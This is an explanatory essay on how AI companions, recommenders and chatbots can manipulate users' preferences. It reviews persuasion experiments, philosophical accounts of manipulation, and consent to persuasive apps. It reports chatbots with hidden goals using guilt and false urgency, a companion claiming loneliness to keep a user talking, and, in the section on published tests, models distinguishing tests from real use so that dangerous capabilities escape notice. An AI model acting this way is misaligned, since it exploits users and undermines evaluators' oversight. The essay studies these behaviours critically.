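The effect on people is less clear than the effect on replies. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial in which some chatbots could draw on earlier conversations and others couldn't. Participants rated the memory of the first group at 83.6 out of 100 and that of the second at 33.0, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. Research on persuasion is divided. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested models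 that knew a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain from this tailoring was small, and contrasts it with a study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

If a product has a page of stored memories, users can read it, and they can ask the same question with memory on and off and compare the replies. The page may not list everything the system has inferred, and it usually doesn't show which memories affected a particular reply.

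### What the persuasion experiments measured

The largest recent experiments on AI and influence concern persuasion, and they are impressive. Most of them do not measure preferences.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main test, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. AI shifted their ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it gave. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching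 since the main test.

Agreement with a policy reflects both beliefs about facts and preferences about what to do, and a single rating can't separate them. Someone who learns that a tax would raise less money than they had thought may start to oppose it while still caring about the same things. A change of mind may also be ordinary rational persuasion, if the information behind it is true and relevant.

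In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults about one of eight real petitions, for seven minutes on average. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the weakest of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the conversations could greatly increase signing without much change in what people wanted.

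Shopping is a clearer case because the system's goal can differ openly from the customer's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 keen readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest. Of the people using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Adding a warning and a clear "Sponsored" label to the chatbot lowered this only to 55.5%, which was not a significant fall.

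Only 22.3% of people reported any steering by the chatbot, and only 14.6% did when it was instructed to hide its intent, though hiding it also made the chatbot less effective. *Whale You Go Green* (2026) cites research in which people were similarly poor at spotting manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less when warned at that moment.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people really wanted the books by offering them a dollar in exchange. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book before the reveal still kept it afterward. This is some evidence that they really preferred that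 particular book, but not that their tastes had changed in a lasting way.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of manipulation with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided cards. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In others, it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. When the topic was public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic if it had been told to use them. Without those instructions 8.8% did, so a hidden goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

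More manipulation did not reliably make the chatbots more successful. In most comparisons, the two kinds of chatbot did about equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other people and raising doubts about the participant's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they tested.

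Their health study comes closest to measuring preference, although it uses the label "belief change". People rated their preference between two invented food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The chatbot told to manipulate reversed more of these preferences than the cards did. The chatbot given only a goal did not reverse more than the cards, and it was worse than them at strengthening existing preferences. A preference between two unfamiliar products, recorded minutes after a sales talk, is very different from what someone wants out of life.

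The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the nearest thing to a test of lasting preference change. The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions rated their intention to seek AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher on a 100-point scale than users of the cold versions did. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later this intention did not differ significantly between versions.

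Meanwhile, the pleasure was fading. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking and wanting. Individually, 23% of participants grew sadder to part from a chatbot while enjoying it less. This pattern was somewhat more common with the warm versions, with roughly one extra case for every 23 people. Few people would ask in advance to want something more while enjoying it less.

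### Why the cause is hard to establish

Even a clear change in what someone wants may have little to do with the system. In simplified form, the change Carla observes in herself over a year has three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{system}} + \Delta_{\text{life}} + \Delta_{\text{asking}}$$

The second term covers everything that would have happened anyway. Carla gets older, learns what she enjoys, changes jobs and adapts to living alone. She may also have started using a companion because her wants were already changing. In the survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or emotional support from it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would count any such difference as an effect of the system.

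The third term arises because asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. Someone who has never thought about how much they like a chatbot has to come up with an answer when asked, and may then act in line with it. Similarly, market researchers know that people become more likely to buy a product after being asked in a survey whether they intend to. Participants in the four-week trial rated their chatbot after every conversation, which ordinary users never do.

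Random assignment solves much of the problem. If two large groups differ only in the system they use, life events and the questioning itself should affect both about equally, so subtracting one group's average change from the other's leaves the effect of the system. In the trial, ratings of how engaging the warm chatbots were fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A study of warm chatbots alone would have missed that rise, which accounted for about half of the narrowing between the two. Sadness at the end of conversations rose with every version, by an average of 1.92 points a week, so if Carla finds it harder to log off in her fourth week, her companion's warmth may be only part of the reason.

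The subtraction gives only the effect of a warm chatbot compared with a cold one. Measuring the effect of using any chatbot would require a group that used none. An average over two thousand people also doesn't show how one of them was affected, and Carla can't observe how her year would have gone without a companion. She can still improve her evidence by recording facts such as when she logged off and which invitations she turned down, since these depend less on her present feelings about the companion than a rating would.

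### A checklist for one system

Carla can't run a trial with thousands of people, but she can ask five questions about her companion. These questions work equally well for a feed or a personal agent.

1. What is its goal? She should look for the quantity the developer tries to raise, in engineering papers, investor calls and product announcements. The conversation itself is a poor source. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda*, had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion called Day, whose aim for each conversation they did not know. When the researchers revealed the aims, some participants felt more in control and others felt they had seen the puppet's strings.

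2. Who pays? A company that lives on subscriptions needs Carla to renew, and one that lives on advertising or commission needs her attention or her purchases. She should find this out before taking advice about what to buy, since a label on the recommendation may not protect her.

3. What does it remember? She can read the stored memories, delete those that are out of date, and repeat an important question with memory off. If the advice changes, she should ask whether the remembered facts were relevant or merely flattering.

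4. What does it do when her interest and its goal part? She can try a case in which she already knows the right answer. For example, she can tell the companion that she has to be up at six and ask it to help her stop by ten, on several evenings, because its replies will vary. With an agent that makes bookings, she can check with the airline.

5. What do published tests show? She should check who ran them, on which version, for how long, with real people or simulated ones, and whether they measured belief, behaviour or preference. Results from one field may not carry over to another: Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between finance and health, and did not test companionship at all. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add, in the *International AI Safety Report*, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.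 Carla should therefore give a bad result more weight than a good one.

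## Whether manipulation needs a justification, and what can supply one

Suppose Carla works through these questions and finds, as she feared, that her companion says it will be lonely because saying so keeps her talking. She still enjoys its company, and wonders whether she needs a justification for putting up with the manipulation. She is free to forgive a wrong, but it helps to know whether there is one. If manipulation is wrong by default, she has a complaint against the developer, and the arrangement is acceptable only if something removes or outweighs that complaint. If manipulation is normally innocent, the guilt trips need no justification.

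### Five positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares the main positions using one case. A captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to keep quiet until it explodes. Her interrogator has run out of arguments, so he manipulates her into revealing where it is, perhaps by playing on her guilt or fear.

Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences has to condemn the interrogator. That position resembles Kant's notorious view that one may never lie, which few philosophers accept.

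A milder position is that manipulation is always wrong to some degree, but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. On this view, the interrogator acts rightly on balance because the lives at stake matter more. Manipulating the terrorist is still somewhat wrong, so the interrogator should have used an honest method if one would have worked.

On a third view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but some circumstances defeat that presumption, and then the manipulation is not wrong in any respect. If the interrogator's circumstances do this, the interrogator has no moral reason to prefer the honest method, even if it would work just as well.

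The philosopher Marcia Baron combines the second and third positions. She holds that some circumstances defeat the presumption, as when a playwright works on an audience's emotions or a footballer feints. In other cases, manipulation is a real wrong, but stronger reasons can outweigh it, such as the need to prevent a great harm that less objectionable means wouldn't stop.

Whether the objection to manipulation is outweighed or defeated matters for Ben, whose running app shames him into training. If the benefit to his fitness only outweighs the wrong, the developer should switch to a plain note about his race in May as soon as the note works as well. If the objection is defeated, perhaps because Ben asked the app to be harsh with him, the developer can use either the shaming or the note. Parmer (2024) points to another difference in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, which is what people owe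 one another afterwards. Someone who breaks a promise to save lives may still owe an apology, but nobody owes a hostage taker an apology for locking him up, because he has forfeited his claim to be left free.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation as such isn't wrong even to some degree, because no feature that would make an act wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He adds that it isn't bad as such either, because people depend on it as a "social lubricant" that eases cooperation and gets round psychological barriers where argument would fail. In his view, it seems bad to us because we think of the worst examples.

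Cohen (2025) opens his book on manipulation with a chapter, *An Elusive Concept*, that describes an ordinary morning to show how common manipulation is. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. You tell your small daughter, who won't get dressed, that getting dressed before you do will prove she is grown up. You then exaggerate a crisis in a message to a touchy colleague, and on the stairs you smile warmly at a landlord whose goodwill you need.

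These examples make it hard to believe that all manipulation is seriously wrong, but most of them are mild. A smile for the landlord is near the bottom of Cohen's sliding scale. Mild cases are harmless, but Carla can infer little from that about a companion that claims a feeling it doesn't have in order to exploit her guilt. Even if Cohen is right about manipulation in general, he recognises that false claims and exploitation can be wrong, and the companion's use of them still needs a justification.

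Philosophers are still arguing about this. De Marco and Davies's editorial *Manipulation*, in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, announced an exchange between Cohen and Robert Noggle for September 2026 and comments by four other philosophers for March 2027. Meanwhile, Baron's combined view is the best working assumption for Carla, because it allows for Cohen's harmless cases without requiring her to prove from scratch that a guilt trip is objectionable.

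### What the wrong might be

What could justify manipulation depends on what is wrong with it. The simplest objection is that it harms people, often leaving them poorer, more isolated or more dependent. Few people think this is the only objection, since manipulation would then be fine whenever it benefited its target. When critics object that a government is manipulating citizens into healthier habits, the government can't answer them just by showing that the citizens are healthier.

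The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a subtler argument from welfare. He points out that manipulators replace people's choices with their own, although people usually know more about their own lives. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to be suspicious of manipulation. This applies even to a recommender with years of data about Ana, because whether she was glad on Saturday morning is the kind of thing Sunstein expects her to know better.

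Many writers instead think manipulation is wrong because it reduces people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. Sunstein gives this as a second, independent reason. If this is right, a person's permission might justify manipulating them, and so might a later gain in their autonomy. For example, a student whose teacher tricks her into taking a demanding course may end up better able to think for herself and with more careers open to her.

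Others object that manipulators treat people as things. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the target. The idea comes from Kant, whose rational agent can seem so intellectual that any appeal to emotion would count as disrespect. Massimo Renzo avoids this difficulty by saying that a manipulator uses the target's own power of choice to serve the manipulator's ends. On this account, benefiting you isn't enough to remove the objection, because even someone who manipulates you towards your own goal has taken over the decision whether and how to pursue it.

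The terms of a relationship may matter too. Patricia Greenspan treats autonomy and these terms as partial explanations of what is wrong with manipulation, each supporting the other. Autonomy best explains the wrong to the person manipulated, while the terms of a relationship help explain why manipulation can be an objectionable way for members of a group to treat one another. Since the terms vary, a tease that is normal between brothers may be out of place between a doctor and a patient. Baron regards manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite fault is influencing others too little, such as failing to step in when a friend is about to drive home drunk, and a strict rule against manipulation would obscure it.

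### The friend and the abusive partner

In the Stanford entry's hardest case for these accounts, a woman decides, freely and after thought, to leave an abusive partner. Weeks later she is tempted to go back. A friend who can't argue her out of it manipulates her into staying away, for example by exaggerating how hurt her sister would be.

The view that manipulation is wrong only because of harm seems incomplete. On that view, the friend did nothing wrong if manipulating her made her safer. But most of us would think it better if the friend had found an honest way to stop her, and that preference makes sense only if manipulation is objectionable even when it does no harm.

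Defenders of the autonomy account can reply in two ways. The first is that the friend did nothing wrong, because the manipulation protected a choice she had made autonomously. The second is that the friend undermined her autonomy for an evening, which explains the regret, but strengthened it over the following years, which explains why the act was right. The second reply fits our reactions better. Renzo would add that the friend, however kind, still treated her as someone to steer.

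In this case, then, the objection to manipulation is outweighed, and changing the details shows what outweighs it. If she has reconsidered over several calm weeks and now wants to try counselling with her partner, the friend can no longer claim to be protecting her own decision, and can appeal only to the danger. If instead the friend hopes to move into her spare room, the manipulation might still keep her safe, but the friend's judgement that nothing else would work is much less trustworthy.

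An AI companion that talked a user out of returning to an abuser would face similar doubts. A developer that rewards long conversations gains when its users have fewer other people to talk to. The companion's advice might be right this time, but it might next try to separate the user from a sister who treats them well.

### Buss on romantic love

The philosopher Sarah Buss thinks autonomy has little to do with whether manipulation needs a justification. She observes that manipulators usually let their targets make their own choices, and depend on their doing so. She also denies that an autonomous person would refuse to be manipulated, since manipulation and deception are common in human life and often benign or valuable. Her best example is romantic love. People falling in love time their replies, hide their worst habits and feign indifference, and many would be sorry to have missed the experience.

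One reply, which the Stanford entry sketches, is that having a choice isn't enough for autonomy. A traveller with a doctored map chooses every turn herself, but she is less able to get where she wants to go. The other reply is that these parts of courtship were never wrong on the autonomy account if autonomous people would welcome them. This seems right, but it makes the account depend on what people would accept, which concedes much of Buss's position.

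Not all courtship is exempt from needing a justification, however. *Sexual liberalism and seduction* argues that some seduction is always presumptively immoral, even without force, fraud or exploitation of desperate circumstances, and that it is sometimes immoral on balance.

Buss's example also depends on flirting being mutual, which it isn't between Carla and her companion. When two people flirt, both take part, and either can be hurt or changed by the other. The companion's developer may lose a subscriber, but it doesn't risk being hurt in that way. If Carla enjoys the companion's coyness as part of a romance she chose to play, Buss's argument gives her some reason not to mind it. It gives her much less reason to accept an appeal to guilt when she is trying to log off.

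### Sales, games and other people's rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) proposes, more radically, that manipulation is never wrong in itself. On this view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference, and making someone reason badly is not a further wrong.

Gibert supports this with cases in which a person's reasoning gets worse but nobody seems to be wronged. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the prices of the sweaters and ties look low and he pays more for them. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because the witness is a charismatic family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish shots. Gibert finds nothing wrong with these acts, not even a small wrong that something else outweighs. She says the same of a negotiator who gets a hostage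 taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, and notes that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology.

Parmer's first reply is that many such tactics are controversial. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should look for a deal that suits both and refrain from bluffing. American lawyers have a duty of candour to the court, and judges can exclude relevant evidence that is likely to mislead a jury. Referees penalise rugby players who fake injuries. These examples weaken Gibert's appeal to intuition only somewhat, because a rule against faking an injury doesn't show that taunting is wrong, and hardly anyone would report the saleswoman for putting the suits by the door.

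Parmer's other reply is stronger. Even if these tactics are permissible, manipulation can still be wrong by default, because the people involved are taking part in an activity with its own competitive conventions. Knocking someone unconscious is wrong by default, and the existence of boxing doesn't disprove this. Boxers give up their claim not to be hit, within limits, for the sake of the sport. Parmer thinks competitors, lawyers and negotiators similarly give up a claim not to be manipulated, and that some shared good justifies the convention. In games the good is the pleasure and artistry of play. In court it may be better evidence: some legal scholars argue that if lawyers needn't disclose damaging facts, both sides will investigate more thoroughly, because neither has to fear what it will find. (Parmer doesn't claim to know whether this is true.)

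Gibert had anticipated an argument like this. In her example, a negotiator may flatter the other side but may not bring up a man's shameful past to unsettle him. If the man had given up his claim not to be manipulated, she asks, why can he still complain about this? Parmer answers that he can complain about the invasion of his privacy, but not about the manipulation. Similarly, if I let you into my house, you aren't trespassing, but I can still object if you break the furniture.

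That answer works, and it brings Gibert and Parmer closer together than they first appear, since both end up appealing to another right in the case of the shameful past. They disagree about cases outside any competition. In an example Parmer takes from Gibert, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, so that he will give up on Sue. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks that, without a general theory of which rights we have, it is arbitrary to grant a right against being misled but deny one against being manipulated.

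The dispute changes little for Carla, since a false claim of loneliness misleads her. It matters more for Ana, whose streaming service hides nothing when it starts the next episode and doesn't obviously infringe any other right. If Gibert is correct, Ana may have no moral complaint, even if her bad habit leaves her tired on Monday. If Parmer is correct, she can object to the manipulation itself unless a convention covers it.

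### Whether users and commercial systems share a convention

Companies could try to use Parmer's argument by saying that everyone knows apps compete for attention, so anyone who opens one has entered the game.

But expecting something to happen is different from taking part in a convention that permits it, as commuters who expect pickpockets at a crowded station show. In Parmer's examples, the participants also know roughly which moves to expect, can make similar moves themselves, and are pursuing a good that the competition helps to produce. Ana's position differs on each count. She knows about the countdown but not about most of what the service has learned to do, and fewer than a quarter of people in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues noticed any steering by the chatbot. She can't make similar moves against a recommender. The shared good is finding a film she will enjoy, and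 it is hard to see how keeping her up past midnight contributes to that.

The companies' best argument may be that manipulation keeps prices down. If it increases viewing, and viewing funds the catalogue, then users collectively get more films for less money. That would be a common good of a sort, but the people who are easiest to manipulate would be funding it for everyone else. A convention that allowed this would need a better defence than that it is profitable.

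The role a system takes on matters even more. A lawyer may play on the jury's feelings but not on her own client's. Coaches, companions and personal agents all present themselves as being on the user's side, so the user is in the client's position. When a personal agent haggles with a hotel, a convention of hard bargaining may justify its tactics against the hotel, but it can't justify manipulating the person the agent is haggling for.

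Some systems share a convention with their users that allows certain kinds of deception. If a father who dislikes video games watches his son lose to a computer opponent that bluffs, the bluff is fair play. But if the game then offers the boy a bundle of coins at a price that "expires in two minutes", and the same offer returns every evening, the false deadline is a bluff that isn't part of the game. A father who can distinguish the two is better placed to judge the game than one who objects to all of it.

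### Whether AI should meet a stricter standard

People tolerate much mild deception from one another. Teachers claim to be confident that a struggling pupil will succeed, and carmakers advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that AI systems shouldn't get the same latitude. Mild deception among humans does limited damage because we expect it and adjust for it, and because we are about equally clever. AI systems can produce far more persuasive material and tailor it to each person, and they may become better at misleading us with carefully chosen truths. We also come to trust them. Tarsney admits following navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route its user past particular billboards.

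The persuasion experiments partly support this argument. If AI beat the elite debaters by supplying more information, an AI that chose its facts selectively could do a lot of damage without lying. But telling chatbots to manipulate added little to their persuasiveness, so the case for a stricter standard rests more on scale and trust than on any special skill at guilt-tripping people.

Under Tarsney's standard, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move a person towards a choice that she would, in "semi-ideal" conditions, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have made. This avoids questions about what a machine intends. Semi-ideal conditions mean that she has been presented with all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. A fully informed Ana already knows how every film ends and might not want to watch any of them, so she has to judge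 what the real Ana should do in her actual circumstances.

The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney deliberately doesn't assume that people reason well in them. If the standard were what a perfectly rational person would choose, somebody would have to decide what is rational, and a developer could justify hiding the side effects of vaccines or exaggerating the benefits of exercise. Tarsney rejects this kind of AI paternalism because in practice it would promote the values of developers and regulators. Researchers can approximate semi-ideal conditions in an experiment, so they could find out what people endorse by asking them.

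For beliefs, the test can be put in simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability a person gives to some claim before an AI speaks, *p′* the probability she gives it afterwards, and *q* the one she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

$$|p' - q| > |p - q|$$

A pupil might think she has a 50% chance of passing an exam when full information would lead her to say 60%. If her AI tutor says it is certain she will pass and her estimate rises to 95%, the tutor has deceived her, because her estimate was 10 points out and is now 35 points out. But the tutor hasn't manipulated her if she keeps studying as a result and would endorse that choice at 60% too. We would forgive a human teacher for exaggerating like this, though under Tarsney's standard the AI tutor should say that her chances are better than she thinks, which is both true and encouraging.

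The standard works well in Carla's case. If she knew how the developer had trained the companion, and had time to consider what she would lose by staying up another hour, she would presumably advise herself to go to bed. An appeal to loneliness that keeps her up is therefore manipulative.

Ben's case is harder. If he would endorse going for a run, a message that shames him into running passes the test, even if he dislikes the method. Tarsney chose to judge outcomes rather than methods because people can sensibly follow trustworthy advice without thinking it through. That is a fair point about advice, but if part of what makes manipulation wrong is that the person is operated like a device, a test of outcomes will miss it. The friend's exaggerations about the sister would also pass without reservation as an influence on choice, though they might well count as deception.

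Another weakness is that the test applies to one choice at a time. Carla might endorse any single late conversation and still be appalled to learn she had three hundred of them last year. She can partly fix this by asking whether, fully informed, she would choose to spend most of her evenings this way. But by the time she answers, those evenings may already have changed her, and more information won't undo that.

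Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, criticizes Tarsney's definition of deception on different grounds. A definition based on effects covers comparatively simple cases as well as the strategic deception that could cause large-scale harm, and it gives researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a system. Berger would require the system to have internal states that work like beliefs and desires, including something like a desire that the other party believe a falsehood. This definition is probably better for someone trying to detect a scheming AI. Carla needs it less, because a simple mechanism can also make her lose an hour's sleep.

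To apply the test properly, researchers would have to compare what people choose by default, what they choose after talking to the AI, and what they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours for a single model, and therefore proposes using other AI systems to check statements and add missing context. Ana can do a rough version herself. On Sunday afternoon, when she is rested and has some reviews at hand, she can write down how she would like to spend next Friday evening, and later compare that with what happened.

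Tarsney's standard is most useful as a minimum. An influence that leads people away from what they would endorse with better information fails the standard whatever its method, and with an AI system Ana doesn't need to prove that anyone intended the effect. An influence that meets the standard may still be objectionable because of how it works.

### What can still justify it

*Permission* can defeat the objection entirely. If Ben tells his running app to shame him whenever he skips a session, and has a fair idea of what that means, it is hard to say that the app treats him as a thing or takes a decision away from him. A request to "get me fit" is much vaguer and probably doesn't cover shame.

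*Benefit* can outweigh the objection when there is no better means. That requirement is demanding, and software developers will find it harder to meet than friends do. The friend of the woman with the abusive partner had one evening and one chance. A developer can send an honest reminder to ten thousand users, count how many go running, and compare that with how many run after the shaming message. A company that hasn't tried the honest version can't claim that manipulation was necessary. And if the shaming message works only slightly better, the small gain may not outweigh the wrong.

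*Protection of others* justifies the interrogator's manipulation, and might justify a chatbot's in rare cases. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been drinking and is about to drive home. It explains the risks and offers to find him a taxi, but he dismisses both. If it then makes him feel guilty by bringing up his daughter, and he puts the keys down, other people on the road are much safer. He may even have forfeited his claim not to be manipulated out of driving, because he was setting out to endanger them. A streaming service will seldom have this justification.

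*Incapacity to respond to reasons* is the justification that fits Klenk's example of parents who manipulate small children. A three-year-old who won't go to bed can't yet weigh being tired tomorrow against playing now, so a parent who turns bedtime into a race isn't overriding a judgement the child could have made. The justification weakens as the child grows. A twelve-year-old with an AI companion can understand most of the reasons for logging off, and needs practice in acting on them. The justification can also apply late in life. If a man with dementia is frightened and asks for his dead wife at three in the morning, his daughter may reasonably want a voice assistant to distract him with music he loves, though he may be well able to say what he wants when he is lucid.

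This last justification doesn't extend to adults who are tired, lonely or drunk, though companies might be tempted to stretch it that far. Ana responds badly to reasons at midnight, but she responded well to them at eight o'clock, and the service could have asked her then when she wanted to stop. If a system waits until its user is too tired to think, her tiredness doesn't excuse its failure to reason with her.

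## Giving permission in advance

Ben and Dana use the same running app. Ben has only asked it to get him fit. Dana tells it, "I want to run three times a week. If I skip a run, shame me." Two days later it rains and she stays on the sofa. The app writes, "You promised. Are you giving up again?" She feels ashamed and goes out. Ben got the same message and reacted the same way, but he hadn't asked the app to shame him.

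Dana's request matters because consent can change what other people are allowed to do. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls consent permissive when it releases someone from a duty, as when a patient's agreement allows a surgeon to operate. If the developer has a duty not to play on Dana's shame, she can presumably release the developer from it.

### Whether permitted influence is still manipulation

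Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, write that manipulation "is not done with the permission of the target". By that definition, Dana's app isn't manipulating her, because she gave it permission. Knowing how the app influences her wouldn't be enough to rule out manipulation, since they also think people can be manipulated by methods they fully understand.

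*Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) has a good example of the difference between knowing about manipulation and permitting it. A Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation. She has no interest in supporting the group, but she pays because she feels bad about walking off with the flower. Even if she sees what he is doing, she hasn't agreed to it.

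Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, thinks permitted influence can still be manipulation. He took eight years to join a pension scheme and would have been glad to be enrolled automatically. He writes that people who agree to such treatment "might be manipulated but their autonomy remains unviolated", and adds that manipulating them may not be even a bit wrong. Permitted influence can also be manipulation on Klenk's carelessness account, since Dana's permission doesn't change why the developer kept the message.

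Wilkinson's usage is safer. If permission meant that there was no manipulation, a developer with any agreement on file could say there was nothing to look into. If we speak of permitted manipulation instead, we naturally ask what exactly Dana permitted. Under both usages, a valid permission defeats the moral objection to whatever it covers.

Dana's instruction also expresses a preference-change preference, since it concerns how the app may change what she wants. Ashton and Franklin would like recommenders to respect such preferences by asking a user before showing her an item likely to change her. To do that, a recommender would have to predict how each item will affect the user, and those effects are hard to establish even with large experiments.

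Preferring something doesn't yet give anyone permission to do it. *When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams, 2011) treats consent as an act that the person must know counts as consent. Ana might be delighted for documentaries to change her tastes without ever having told anyone so. Ben goes running when the app shames him, and a learning program will readily treat that as success. But his running doesn't show a developer that he wants the shaming or has permitted it.

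### The conditions for valid permission

Mandava and Millum list five conditions for informed consent. The person must be able to decide, the other party must disclose the relevant information, and the person must understand it, decide voluntarily and indicate agreement. They were writing about patients who join medical trials. Dana is agreeing to something more open-ended, and the program will keep learning, so her permission also needs a stated aim and scope, and she must be able to withdraw it.

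A person's capacity to give permission depends on the decision. Most adults can judge in advance whether a few harsh messages would do them good. But someone recovering from an eating disorder might be able to choose a mortgage and still have trouble judging how shame about exercise will affect her.

To understand the method, Dana has to know more than its purpose. "Shame me" at least names the mechanism, but she should also see the harshest message the app might send and know whether it will learn which messages hurt most. Otherwise she may agree to January's messages and get much worse ones in March. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Colburn's objection that unconscious methods leave people with preferences whose origin they can't correctly understand. If Dana comes to love running, she will at least know that shame played a part.

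Pressure can also invalidate permission. Mandava and Millum suggest that a threat invalidates consent when it leaves the person no reasonable alternative, as a robber's gun does but a threat to splash someone's shoes does not. Few fitness apps threaten their users, but an app could manipulate Dana into agreeing to manipulation, for instance by truthfully telling her that all her friends chose the tough setting. Mandava and Millum hold that manipulation invalidates consent only if it deceives the person about relevant facts. They think playing on guilt or peer pressure is wrong, but that the person's agreement can still count.

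That seems right for the flower, since the passer-by can't fairly demand her money back an hour later. But it seems too lenient for Dana, who would be giving up some of her protection against further pressure. Hyams points out that certain limits on consent apply only when enough is at stake, and such a limit seems warranted here. The developer should ask her neutrally and leave the setting off unless she turns it on.

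A company can also create the situation that makes agreeing sensible. In another of Mandava and Millum's cases, Peter invites John to an expensive restaurant and then pretends to have forgotten his wallet. When the bill comes, it may be reasonable for John to pay, but he would never have gone had he known. An app puts Dana in John's position if it stores a year of her training for free and then denies her access unless she accepts "motivational messaging". In a starker example from Hyams, I push you down a hole and you agree to pay me a million pounds for a rope. If Ana's streaming service disrupted her bedtime and then offered, for a fee, to nag her into going to bed, her agreement would be suspect for much the same reason.

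The scope matters because, as Parmer argues, people can give up one claim and keep the rest. Dana has agreed to be shamed about missed runs. She hasn't agreed to remarks about her weight, to messages her colleagues can see, or to being shamed into buying shoes. A stated aim helps with cases nobody thought to list. If she twists her ankle, a message that gets her out running anyway will add a run to her total but won't help her get fit for a half-marathon.

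Finally, she must be able to withdraw. Withdrawing should take one step, with no farewell message designed to change her mind. Even then, she may still be under pressure. Ana can stop the countdown to the next episode whenever she likes, but at midnight she lets it run. *Self++* (2026), which concerns AI in virtual and augmented reality, is therefore too optimistic in arguing that users who can always contest, override and revoke an influence are free of manipulative pressure because they have a way out.

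### Methods that fail if described

Some methods stop working once the person knows about them. If the coach tells Dana that it will announce one kilometre to go when there are two, she will add a kilometre. Greenspan gives examples that don't involve software. A teacher hides problems in a subject that might put beginners off, and a friend draws a melancholy person's attention to the good things in his life when it has lately gone badly. Someone who wants to dwell on his misfortunes may resist if the friend announces the plan.

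People can permit a class of methods without knowing when or how someone will use it. If valid permission required a full description of every act, nobody could permit these methods. Ashton and Franklin compare this with film classification, which tells viewers that a film contains violence, so they can avoid it, but doesn't tell them who dies. Similarly, Dana could allow the coach to understate the remaining distance by up to a tenth. When the screen shows 2 kilometres, she knows only that the true distance is between 2 and about 2.2. The trick can still work, but she has limited how far it can mislead her.

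Dana has more control when she permits a specific trick than when she permits a class of tricks, because she can judge in advance exactly what will happen. If she permits a class, the developer or the learning program picks the instance, so she needs limits that she can state and later check. The distance rule has such limits, since it covers one subject and sets a maximum, and her watch can show whether it was broken. "Use whatever psychology works" also describes a class, but one so wide that she can't have a fair idea of what she has agreed to.

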